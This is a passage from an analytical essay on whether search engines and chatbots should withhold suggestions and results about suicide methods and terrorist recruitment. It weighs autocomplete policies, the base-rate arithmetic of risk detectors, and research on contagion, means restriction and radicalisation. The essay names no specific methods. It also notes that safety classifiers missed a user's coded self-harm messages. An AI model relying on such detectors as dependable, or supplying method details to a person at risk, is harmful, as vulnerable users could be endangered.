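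Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific content, and for suggestions that help people understand current events. These exceptions are difficult to apply to suggestions, which are too short to include the kind of explanation an article about ISIS can give for describing the group's recruitment. "History of isis" is plainly educational, but "how does isis recruit" could come from a student or a potential recruit, and a moderator can't tell which from the wording.

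Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, has no comparable list for suggestions. Microsoft promises to keep Bing's suggestions from inadvertently leading people to harmful, offensive or misleading content. It uses software and manual intervention, sometimes in advance and sometimes after a problem has appeared. Like Google, it promises that these measures will never stop anyone from typing a full query.

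Microsoft therefore mainly promises not to surprise users. Someone looking for a suicide method would not be surprised by a suggestion about methods, so Bing could keep that promise and still help the person refine the search. Google also wants to avoid shocking people, but its rule on dangerous content applies even if the searcher expected the suggestion, so on paper it offers more protection to a person in danger.

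Microsoft is more specific about web results. It treats pages that promote suicide methods as having low authority, which counts against them in the ranking. But it also says Bing will provide relevant results, even from less credible sources, when someone shows a clear intent to find specific information, as a search for suicide methods often does.

### Too little removed, and too much

When Vice's reporter tested the search engines around 2015, Bing offered method-related suggestions for searches that produced none on Google. Microsoft's help page on suggestions at the time did not mention excluding anything. Yahoo left out most method-related suggestions, apart from a few news headlines, even though Bing's technology powered its search. One reporter's searches cannot show how often people saw such suggestions, but the contrast with Yahoo suggests that filtering them was technically feasible.

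Google made the opposite mistake after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. People who began typing searches about the attack got no suggestions about it. Senator Roger Marshall asked Google why, and Mark Isakowitz (2024), its head of government affairs for the United States and Canada, replied that Google barred suggestions about hypothetical violence against current political figures. The rule did not apply to historical figures, so suggestions about the attempt on President Truman's life still appeared.

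Until the attack on Trump, the rule had worked as Google intended, because a suggestion about assassinating him could only have concerned something that had not happened. After the attack, the same words described the biggest news story in the country. Google said it improved the system as a whole instead of restoring individual suggestions by hand. A separate bug had stopped suggestions after "President Donald", but it also affected searches for Barack Obama and other former presidents, which is some evidence against the theory that Google was targeting Trump.

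Hazen and colleagues had already proposed that, in cases like this, an otherwise problematic suggestion be allowed while its subject is in the news. That would have suited the Trump case, but it would be dangerous for suicide, because after a famous person dies that way, autocomplete could show the method when searches for the person's name are at their peak.

The second mistake was more serious than the first. People looking for news about Trump lost a few seconds, while Bing may have given a person in danger an idea that they did not have before. This is a good reason to filter suggestions about suicide strictly, but removing too much can also do harm. In a letter to Microsoft, Citizen Lab (2022), a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Bing was withholding the names of Chinese party leaders, dissidents and other people politically sensitive in China. These were the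 second largest category of withheld names, after names connected with eroticism. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians*, this happened in the United States and Canada as well as in China, and people named Dick were affected too. A crude word list could explain why Bing withheld the name Dick. The political names are more troubling, because a searcher in Toronto who never sees a dissident's name suggested cannot tell that anyone removed it.

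Removing negative suggestions can also bias the list that remains. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure whose most common completions are "is a liar", "is a joke" and "is evil". If a filter removes these, the list may include "is right", "is awesome" and "is great", and the search engine then appears to promote that person. They suggest withholding strongly positive completions as well, which would leave only neutral ones.

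### What users want removed

In *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), Shagun Jhaver described interviews with 20 regular search engine users. They broadly agreed that companies should at least remove overtly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. They also counted fake news and stereotypes about particular groups as inappropriate, based on their ideas of truth and decency and their experience of other media. They had more trouble with borderline cases, where they wanted both reliable information and a range of viewpoints but found it hard to say how a company should balance the two.

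Most participants held the search companies responsible for deciding which suggestions to withhold, and expected more of them than of social media platforms. They also saw a role for lawmakers, website owners and users. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common these views are among the public, but they show what people find lacking in the current arrangements. All the participants agreed that the tools for reporting a suggestion were hard to find. They wanted companies to tell them what happened to a report and why, and to show where each suggestion had come from.

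Companies have a reason to resist the last of these requests. Hazen and colleagues note that search engines have mostly kept their filtering methods secret so that manipulators cannot work around them. This is a fair reason not to publish a block list, but a weak one for not replying to someone who reports a suggestion. That person already knows which suggestion was at issue and learns little about the filter from being told whether it was removed.

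Participants also often asked for personal controls, such as blocking certain words from their own suggestions. Bing's setting only turns all suggestions on or off. A word filter would help someone recovering from self-harm who does not want to see the subject whenever a few letters happen to match. It would help a person in an acute crisis much less. They are unlikely to have set it up beforehand and could switch it off in seconds, so what the company withholds by default would still matter most.

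## What a query reveals about the person typing it

Once someone submits a query, the search engine or chatbot has to respond, even though it may have little information about that person. Premise 1 of the argument for withholding requires only that some of the people submitting these queries are at risk. But a company also needs to know roughly how many are, because when it withholds something from them, it usually withholds it from everyone else who typed the same words.

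### Who sends the same words

Very different people can submit an identical query:

| Who is asking | Why they ask about suicide methods | Why they ask how to join a terrorist group |
|---|---|---|
| Person at risk, or potential recruit | They are thinking of acting | They want to join |
| Parent | They found a worrying search on a child's phone | Their child has started to praise the group |
| Nurse, or teacher | They are assessing a patient | They suspect that someone is grooming a pupil |
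| Novelist | A character dies by suicide | A character is recruited |
| Student | They are writing about prevention | They are writing about extremism |
| Content moderator | They must decide whether a post gives instructions | They must decide whether a post is recruitment |

The second list could be longer, since curiosity and jokes probably had a lot to do with the "isis" suggestion of 2015. The categories also overlap. A nurse can be suicidal, and a person who was only curious last month may be in danger now. A company therefore can't sort people into safe and unsafe types, and can at best estimate the probability that a particular search came from someone who was in danger at the time.

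### Why most flags can be wrong

Like a filter for dangerous suggestions, a detector of people at risk can produce more false alarms than correct flags. As an invented example, suppose that a search engine receives a million searches that mention suicide, and that 20,000 of them come from people at risk of acting. A detector that catches 80% of those searches and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 16,000 correct flags and 49,000 false alarms.

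| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flagged searches come from people at risk. The general formula is

P(risk | flag) = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

where r is the share of searches that come from people at risk (the *base rate*), s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags.

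The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If the million searches all asked for practical instructions, perhaps 20% would come from people at risk. The same detector would then flag 160,000 searches correctly and 40,000 wrongly, so four in five flags would be correct. That share would be much lower for terrorism. If one in 10,000 people who ask how to join a terrorist group is a potential recruit, then among a million who ask, the detector would flag 80 potential recruits and 49,995 other people.

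A real detector shows the same effect. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the detector's results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The detector, itself a language model, flagged all six and correctly passed 589 of the other 594 (99.2%), yet only 6 of its 11 flags were right. With so few true cases, the 100% catch rate is very uncertain, and the researchers' confidence interval extends down to 54%.

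The detector was deliberately made oversensitive because clinicians reviewed what it flagged. A missed case could have been far more serious than a false alarm, which took some of a clinician's time. Whether five false alarms in 11 is too many depends on what happens after a flag.

### When withholding is worth the cost

This can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that the person is at risk, H the harm that withholding would prevent if they are, and B the benefit they would lose if they are not. The company should withhold when

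p × H > (1 − p) × B

or, put another way, when p is greater than B / (H + B).

H is easy to overestimate. It is the badness of the outcome multiplied by the chance that withholding the information prevents it, and that chance is small if the person can find the same information elsewhere in a minute. Any harm that withholding does to a person at risk, who may feel turned away or may have wanted to read without acting, must also be subtracted from H.

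The same rule works for adding something, with B as the cost to people who didn't need it. Here are some more invented values, in arbitrary units:

| Response | Harm prevented (H) | Cost to others (B) | Justified when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the information | 50 | 5 | 9.1% |
| Adding a helpline | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

In this example, a helpline prevents only a tenth as much harm as a block, but it burdens other people 500 times less, so a far lower probability justifies it. Each flagged search among the million above has a 25% chance of coming from someone at risk, which is enough to justify either response. Each unflagged search has a 0.4% chance, which is enough for a helpline but too low for a block. The search engine should therefore show the helpline on all million searches and use the detector only to decide which ones to block.

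The threshold for blocking is much less certain than the one for the helpline. If the information were worth ten times as much to the other searchers, blocking would require a probability of 50%, which even the flagged searches would not reach. If the helpline burdened them ten times as much, its threshold would still be only 2%. The rule also assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for a loss to another. Someone who thinks adults have a right to the information would reject that assumption.

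For terrorism, p is probably much smaller and H much larger. If one searcher in 10,000 is a potential recruit, withholding a page is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents per recruit is at least about 10,000 times the benefit each other searcher loses. H could be that large because an attack can kill many people, but it has to be reduced to account for cases where withholding the page would have changed nothing.

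### What search histories show

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would have to link each person's searches to what happened to that person. Few have done this. Most research on searches and mental health uses totals for whole populations, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*.

*Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders Who Are Hospitalized* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021) studied 43 people aged 15 to 30 who had been hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The participants downloaded their Google histories, and the researchers read all 37,738 queries from the three months before each of 63 admissions. Twenty-seven people (63%) had made searches related to suicide. Nine had looked up the method they planned or used. Others had searched for news, quotations or a television drama about suicide.

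Even more of them, 33 people (77%), had looked for help, such as a clinic, a named therapist or information about what happens on a psychiatric ward, but only three had searched for a crisis line. At least 17 of the 43 must therefore have searched both about suicide and for help, so a system that treats these searches as coming from different people would be wrong about them.

The timing also varied. Four people made all their suicide-related searches in the last week before admission, but 14 made all of theirs at least four weeks before. A detector that flagged only a burst of searches in the final days would have missed those 14.

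These results are good evidence for premise 1, since some people in serious danger clearly do make such searches. They don't show how likely it is that a given searcher is in danger. Moon and colleagues looked back at the searches of people known to be at risk, whereas a search engine has to infer the risk from the search. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million are at risk and that 63% of them search about suicide. If just 1% of everyone else does too, searchers who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by about 16 to one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate the real percentage for everyone else.

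The study was also small, came from a single hospital system, and missed searches that people had deleted or made in private mode. The researchers had read each patient's clinical records, which a search engine normally doesn't have, but they still left out ambiguous searches when they had no further context.

Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, dealt with the missing comparison group by comparing each person's searches before a suicide attempt with that person's usual pattern. They obtained 349,922 queries from 26 people who had attempted suicide, and could date 30 attempts to within two weeks. They examined the 7, 15, 30 and 60 days before each of these attempts. Depending on the period, between 15 and 19 of the 30 attempts followed an unusual change in searches.

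That is less promising than it sounds, because the researchers tracked 11 kinds of change and counted one as unusual if it fell in the most extreme 1% at either end of the person's normal range. If the 11 were independent, about a fifth of ordinary periods would show at least one unusual change by chance. The changes also differed from person to person. Searches became unusually close in meaning to suicide methods before only 7 of the 30 attempts, and anger was just as common a sign. Only one of the 33 participants who remembered seeing a helpline link had acted on it, so H for a helpline may be small. Showing the link can still be worthwhile even if H is very small.

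Some of the same researchers then tried a much larger study, which followed people for a year and surveyed them every two weeks. In *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations* (2026), Comtois, Smythe and colleagues explain why it was difficult. They wanted 1,000 participants but got 485 from 15,120 initial records. Most of the others dropped out or refused, some could not download their data, and 489 records were fraudulent. Because everyone in the study had suicidal thoughts at the start, it may show when such people are in most danger, but not how rare they are among all searchers.

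Comtois and colleagues judge that researchers are getting better at identifying who is at risk of suicide, but still do no better than chance at predicting when. Search companies could help, but they don't publish their methods for detecting suicide risk or how accurate those methods are. They may not know the accuracy themselves, because they rarely find out whether a user went on to attempt suicide, and the hospitals that know about the attempts don't have the users' searches.

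### How many chatbot users show signs of risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week (150,000 per 100 million) have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI described its safeguards again in May 2026 but gave no new estimate.

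The 2025 figure is uncertain because it depends on a detector. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change the result. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. But the figure also leaves out people who are in danger and never mention it.

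The estimate still supports premise 1, because the number of people would be large even if OpenAI were wrong by a factor of ten. It also shows how hard detection is on a general chatbot. If 0.15% of conversations involved someone at risk, a detector with the accuracy measured on Ash would be correct in only 15% of the conversations it flagged.

But 0.15% is a share of all users, most of whom are asking about recipes or code. Judging the withholding rule requires the share among people who ask about suicide methods, which is surely much higher. OpenAI could estimate it by checking how many of those conversations contain other signs of danger, but neither post gives that figure.

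### What a conversation adds

A question about finding a new home for a dog is ordinary on its own, but it can be a warning sign of suicide if the person asking has just written that nobody would miss them. A chatbot that receives both messages can be designed to recognize the risk, whereas a search engine that receives only the question about the dog has no basis for detecting it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to make this kind of connection. In difficult test conversations where the danger emerged gradually, its rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely in these tests. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that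 ChatGPT can use in a later chat. They are kept for a limited time and used only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

People sometimes tell a chatbot things that they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died after telling a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

Some messages make no sense without the earlier ones. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the app Ash who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier was not triggered, because the messages did not explicitly mention self-harm or suicide.

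Context can also lower the estimated risk. A nurse may describe the ward, and a novelist may paste in the chapter. A student who has spent an hour asking about a terrorist group's history looks less dangerous than someone who has spent it asking whom to contact. But a chatbot can't check any of this, and a person in danger can claim to be a novelist. Software can also misjudge the text it is given. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated its seriousness.

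### Privacy, and responding to the words alone

Better inference requires more information about the person, but many people type things into a search box because they expect nobody to read them. In the study by Areán and colleagues, 40 of 59 participants thought using search histories to prevent suicide could be useful, but 34 worried about its accuracy and 19 about privacy. One said it "feels like I am being spied on." Another always searched in private mode so that technology companies would not know. If more people did that, detectors would miss some of the people they were built to find.

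Chat logs are at least as intimate as search queries. A reviewer in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Mistakes can also have serious consequences. Several of Areán and colleagues' participants feared an overreaction, including armed police at the door. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but did not say what they concerned.

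A company can respond to a query without profiling the person who typed it, by giving everyone who submits the same words the same helpline or refusal. OpenAI now combines this approach with limits that depend on the user. Under rules it announced in October 2026, ChatGPT gives everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Other limits apply only when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, and OpenAI plans to extend these to people it predicts are under 18.

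Responding only to the words of a query also makes the response consistent. In *Abyss or Shelter?*, Haim, Arendt and Scherr simulated 1,200 people searching Google in German for a week in February 2015. The simulated searchers' histories made almost no difference to the pages listed, but 86 of them saw a helpline from their first search onwards, while others who began with the same queries never saw one. The researchers suspected that Google had attached a lasting tag to each searcher, perhaps at random, and Google did not answer their questions. The finding is too old to describe Google today, but a rule based only on the query would have treated those searchers the same.

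Such a rule is weak because people in danger often don't use the obvious words. Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues point out in *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries* that software that looks for terms like "suicide" may miss searches about particular means, which could be more dangerous. A longer list of terms would catch more of these searches, but also many more harmless ones.

A company can show a helpline even when the searcher is unlikely to be at risk, so it can do this for a long list of queries and gain little by working out who each searcher is. Blocking requires a much higher probability of risk, which gives companies a reason to build profiles. They can avoid profiling by blocking the same words for everyone, but then neither a nurse nor a patient at risk can find the information.

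## Whether information about methods increases harm

Premise 2 of the argument for withholding is that what a search engine or chatbot shows people makes suicide more likely or more deadly. It contains three causal claims: that exposure to the subject of suicide can create a wish to die, that information can lead someone who already wants to die to attempt suicide, and that information can make an attempt more likely to be fatal.

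These would show up differently in the statistics. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people with suicidal thoughts look up methods, that 500 of them would have attempted suicide anyway, and that 5% of attempts are normally fatal:

| Effect of the information | Attempts | Share fatal | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| More people make an attempt | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Attempts become deadlier | 500 | 8% | 40 |
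| Both | 600 | 8% | 48 |

In the third row, 15 more people die even though the number of attempts stays the same, so a study that counted only attempts would miss the harm.

### Whether exposure creates the wish

*Suicide contagion* is a rise in suicidal behaviour after exposure to accounts of suicide, and the best evidence for it comes from news about celebrities. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of media reports of celebrity suicides. Suicides rose by 13% after these reports, and when the reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. The evidence spans Australia, North America, Europe and Asia from 1947 to 2016, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*.

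Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily figures from South Korea and found that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity suicide. This is good evidence that the reports caused the rise, because the timing of a celebrity's death is unrelated to most other people's troubles. But such a fast rise suggests that the news mainly affected people who were already close to acting. There is also some evidence of a wider effect. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, modelled the aftermath of celebrity suicides in the United States in 2014 and 2018, and estimated that suicidal thoughts became more common for a time after each.

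News coverage reaches people who weren't looking for it, whereas someone who searches for a suicide method already has suicide in mind. *The Control of Suicide Promotion over the Internet*, a chapter in a book on the ethics of suicide, calls television a "push" technology and the internet a "pull" technology for this reason. Research on suicide contagion therefore applies more directly to unrequested suggestions than to answers users asked for.

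The distinction isn't clear-cut, however, because people who search about suicide often come across methods without asking for them. Biddle, Derges and colleagues (2018), in *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, interviewed 13 young people from the general population, most of whom had had suicidal thoughts. They tended to enter broad search terms, click on the first results and follow links from there. About half had viewed material on methods, some of it by accident. Most exposure may not start with a search. In the Australian survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, 51.6% of respondents had come across self-harm or suicide content online, but only 10.1% had looked for it.

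Sueki, Yonemoto and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, surveyed 5,495 Japanese adults twice, six weeks apart. About half had looked up methods or consulted a stranger online about their mental health in the month before the study began, or had at some time told a stranger online that they wanted to die. Of these, 1,242 had looked up methods. After adjusting for mental health, income, coping skills and other differences, the researchers found that looking up methods predicted a change in suicidal thoughts that was 0.45 points worse, on a scale from 0 to 26.

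The adjusted result means that people who had looked up methods improved less than otherwise similar people, not that they got worse. The average score of the whole internet-use group fell from 8.5 to 8.0, while the comparison group stayed at 2.4. People with unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average. The smaller improvement might be an effect of what the searchers read, but the two groups started so far apart that they probably also differed in ways the survey didn't measure. Even if the reading caused the whole difference, the effect was small.

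### Whether it turns a wish into an attempt

Nobody could ethically run a trial that randomly assigned suicidal people to receive instructions, so the evidence on whether information about methods increases harm is indirect. Mars, Heron and colleagues (2015), in *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm*, analysed questionnaires from 3,946 people aged 21 in south-west England. Overall, 3.1% had visited sites with information on how to hurt or kill oneself, but the figure was 20.6% among those who had harmed themselves with suicidal intent and 4.7% among those who had harmed themselves without it.

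The link between searching for suicide methods and attempting suicide is strong, but the survey measured both at the same time, so the attempts may have come before the searches. People with stronger suicidal intent are also more likely both to search and to make an attempt. The survey could therefore have found much the same link even if the information had no effect.

Interviews give a better idea of the order of events. Besides the 13 young people, Biddle and colleagues interviewed 20 hospital patients who had seriously harmed themselves. Three-quarters of the patients had researched methods for a planned attempt, and the research often shaped what they did next. Their searches became more specific as their intent grew. This suggests that the intention often came before the research, although one of the young people planned an attempt based on a film before she was seriously considering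 suicide.

Information also put some patients off, because reading about how an attempt might go wrong could make them reject a method that seemed risky or unpleasant. Accurate information can therefore sometimes delay an attempt, though a person who rejects one method has not necessarily decided to live. On this evidence, information clearly affects how some people plan an attempt, but whether it raises the number of attempts is unknown.

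### Whether it makes attempts deadlier

The patients' accounts support this claim more strongly. Many began researching methods after surviving an attempt they had not researched, and they wanted the next one to be fatal.

Records of deaths show that people who search also differ in the methods they use. In *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide*, Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues (2024) examined deaths among people who had been in contact with UK mental health services. Clinicians knew whether 9,875 of these patients had used the internet in connection with suicide. Of those, 759 had, and 69% of the 759 had done so to get information about methods. The researchers compared each of the 759 with five other patients of the same sex and similar age who had also died by suicide but were not known to have used the internet this way. One uncommon type of method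 accounted for 10.3% of deaths among the known internet users and 1.3% among the comparison patients.

A gap that large is hard to explain unless information influenced the choice of method, although people already drawn to an unusual method may also have needed to look it up. But everyone in the study had died, so it can't show whether the information made death more likely. Testing that would require comparing them with people who searched and survived.

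*Online harms?* (Rodway, Tham and colleagues, 2023) covers 544 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK between 2014 and 2016. Official records showed that 68 had searched for information about methods. Of those, 21 died by a method they had searched for, about 4% of all the deaths. The true share could be higher because investigators did not examine every phone and computer, but a match doesn't prove that the search changed the outcome. Rodway and colleagues say the causal role of online experience is unclear.

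The best reason to think that the choice of method matters comes from *means restriction*, which prevents suicide by making lethal means harder to obtain. Means restriction would save nobody if people simply switched to something equally lethal. In 1988 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew described how suicides fell in England and Wales as a common household hazard became much less toxic. This hazard accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963, or roughly 2,300 deaths, and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, total suicides per year fell from 5,714 to 3,693, a drop of about 2,000. Other factors may have contributed, but suicide was becoming more common in most of Europe at the time, so few people seem to have switched methods.

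The reverse can happen when a new method becomes widely known. *Suicide Methods in Asia*, a research review, describes a method that spread through news media and the internet in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan. The people who used it differed from those who used other methods, and the reviewers think it likely that some would not otherwise have died by suicide. Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017), in *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?*, cite a study in which 87% of people who had survived an attempt by this method said the media had influenced their choice.

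Paul and colleagues found a similar rise in Germany, where yearly deaths by one type of method went from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015. Overall, suicide became more common among women but did not increase significantly among men. Men may have switched from other methods, or the 278 extra deaths among them may have been too few to stand out in the total.

Means restriction is only indirect evidence about search engines, because making a product less toxic protects everyone who might have used it, while withholding a web page doesn't change the product. But means restriction does show that the method people use affects how many die, and the studies of patients show that information affects which method some people use. Information therefore probably turns some attempts that people would have survived into fatal ones, though how often is unknown.

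### Search volumes and suicide rates

If looking up methods caused many deaths, we might expect suicides to rise when searches do. Google publishes the relative popularity of search terms through Google Trends, so many researchers have tested this, with conflicting results.

In Germany, Paul and colleagues found that deaths by the method that was spreading rose along with searches related to it, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.93 for every combination of age and sex. But searches for "depression" correlated with those deaths about as strongly, at 0.68 to 0.99. The study had only nine yearly figures, and over so short a period almost any two rising trends will be strongly correlated. Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017) controlled for such spurious correlations in four countries and found search volumes a poor guide to suicide rates (*Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting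 of national suicide rates*).

*Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) examined whether suicide deaths rose with searches for the names of websites that promote suicide. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, deaths by two types of method were more common when there were more of these searches, deaths by a third type were less common in the following months, and total suicide deaths did not change significantly. That is what we would expect if young people had switched methods. Among adults under 65, total suicide deaths rose by up to 10%. But a second statistical model linked the searches to total suicide deaths among the young and found no link among adults. Because the results depend so much on the model, neither is a safe basis for policy.

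Searches may be more closely related to attempts than to deaths. Onie, Coleshill and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking suicide related searches and their association with suicide rates*, found that Indonesian provinces with more suicide-related searches tended to have more recorded attempts, but not consistently more suicides. In Australia, searches for some terms rose and fell with hospital admissions for self-harm, but searches for none of the terms did so with suicides. Khodabandehloo, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *The association between Google Trends suicide-related Internet searches and self-harm hospitalizations*, found a similar but weak link in Canada between searches for one method-seeking term and self-harm admissions. Onie and colleagues also grouped Indonesian searches by the lethality of the method. Searches for highly lethal methods were associated with both attempts and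 suicides, and searches for less lethal ones only with attempts. This is consistent with the claim that information makes attempts deadlier, but equally consistent with people looking up methods they already intend to use.

Most of these researchers had to guess which search terms people at risk use. For *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead asked 196 people who had used mental health services to provide their own search terms, then compared the popularity of those terms with monthly suicides in Great Britain. They found 18 significant links among hundreds of tests. Most of these links were weak, and some were negative. For example, a rise in searches related to one type of method was followed two months later by a fall in patients' suicides. None of the searches for sites that promote suicide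 had a significant link with deaths.

Even a strong and consistent correlation would not show how searching affected the person who searched. Suppose searches about methods rise by 10,000 in a month and suicides rise by ten. The ten people who died may not have searched. A celebrity's death could have raised both figures, or the deaths could have led other people to search. In Britain, some searches did rise a month or two after suicides had. A flat suicide rate would not show that searching is harmless either, because a few deaths caused by searching would be hard to detect among thousands of others.

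The same problem arises when the population effect is real. If news coverage raises the number of suicides from 100 to 113, it caused about one in nine of the deaths, but the figures don't identify which ones. *The Control of Suicide Promotion over the Internet* gives this as one reason a court can't infer from population studies that a particular person would have lived.

### Searchers who also find help

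Withholding results could also do harm if it kept people from something useful. In the survey by Mars and colleagues, 8.2% of people had visited sites offering help and 3.1% had visited sites about methods. Of those who had visited sites about methods, 81% had also visited help sites. *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap among 523 UK patients who had gone online because of suicidal thoughts. About 61% had looked for methods and 57% for help. On average they rated the experience as neither helpful nor harmful, though those who had looked for methods rated it slightly worse.

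These surveys covered long periods, so the same person may have looked for help and for methods months apart. The hospital patients in Biddle and colleagues' study said they rarely looked for help online and deliberately avoided it when their intent was strongest. Many of the young people, who were less certain, moved back and forth between looking for help and looking for methods in one session. Good search results may therefore help people who are undecided much more than people who have made up their minds.

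Some accounts of suicidal crises seem to protect readers. Researchers call this the *Papageno effect*, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys remind him of another way out. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on media and violence, cites research in which newspaper reports that described a suicide method were associated with more suicides, and reports about coping with fewer. Randomised trials support the finding about coping. In 2022 Niederkrotenthaler and others pooled eight trials of stories of hope and recovery and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable participants. The trials did not measure whether the stories prevented deaths.

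Biddle and colleagues interviewed one young person who had clicked on a page that seemed to promote suicide but was written to talk readers out of it. The page seemed kind, and the young person put the phone down and went to sleep. A hospital patient who came across similar pages dismissed them and kept looking for facts. Blocking every page that mentions suicide would remove stories of recovery along with the instructions. Research on contagion and on coping supports judging a page by what it contains, and treating a description of a method as the main warning sign.

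### If the information is available anyway

A common objection to withholding information about methods is that people will find it elsewhere. Paul and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2014 more than half of the English-language pages returned for suicide-related searches explained how to carry out a highly lethal method. Some patients in Biddle and colleagues' study found what they wanted on factual pages that were written for other readers and that no search engine could reasonably remove.

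The availability of the same information elsewhere weakens the case for withholding it but does not defeat it. Suppose that hiding a set of pages would prevent ten deaths a year if nobody could find the information elsewhere. If 80% of those people found it elsewhere within minutes and acted as they would have anyway, hiding the pages would prevent two deaths a year. A company would then have to weigh two deaths, rather than ten, against the disadvantages to everyone else.

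Some of the 80% might not act as before, because crises are often short and a delay can give them time to pass. In 2009 the psychiatrist Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues reported on 82 patients who had attempted suicide, nearly half of whom said they had acted within ten minutes of first thinking of it. Many people who get through a crisis also survive in the long run. In 1978 Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one American site, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

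But people in very short crises may not be the ones who search. Someone who acts within ten minutes has little time to read, while many of the hospital patients had researched methods repeatedly and checked one source against another. A few extra clicks would probably not have stopped them. Delay is most likely to help people who are distressed enough to search but not determined enough to keep searching. The young people in the same study are a good example, since they mostly clicked on whatever came up first. For them, what a search engine suggests or ranks highly could matter a great deal, even though the same information is available elsewhere.

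People can also switch to a method they already know about, which no search engine can prevent. The fall in suicides in England and Wales suggests that many people don't switch, at least when the method they had in mind becomes less dangerous. Nobody has measured whether this also holds when people only lack information about a method.

### Search and terrorist recruitment

Three similar claims can be made about terrorism: that exposure to propaganda creates sympathy for a group, that information helps a sympathiser to join or plan an attack, and that information makes the attack deadlier. There is much less evidence for these claims than for those about suicide, because far fewer people commit terrorist offences than attempt suicide, and researchers mostly study those who have been caught.

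*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) examined 223 people convicted of terrorist offences in the UK and found online activity connected with radicalisation or attack planning in 61% of cases. Those who had planned an attack were more likely to have learned something online for their offence than those who had only given support. This fits the claim that information helps people to plan, but the study had no comparison group of people who read the same material and did nothing. British law makes it a crime to possess or share some terrorist material, so for some offenders the internet use may have been the offence itself.

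A British government study by Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2021), based on professionals' assessments of 235 convicted extremists, found that the internet had become more important in radicalisation over time, but often alongside in-person contact. The assessors generally considered people radicalised mainly online to be less committed to a group or cause, and less willing and able to commit violence, than those radicalised in person. If that holds more widely, reading extremist material found through a search engine may be less dangerous than meeting a recruiter, though a search could still lead to such a meeting.

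Studies of the general public have found that people who encounter or seek out extremist material online tend to hold more radical views. As with suicide, this may be because people with such views seek out the material. Experiments can establish which comes first, but they usually measure attitudes soon after a brief exposure, not later actions such as joining an armed group.

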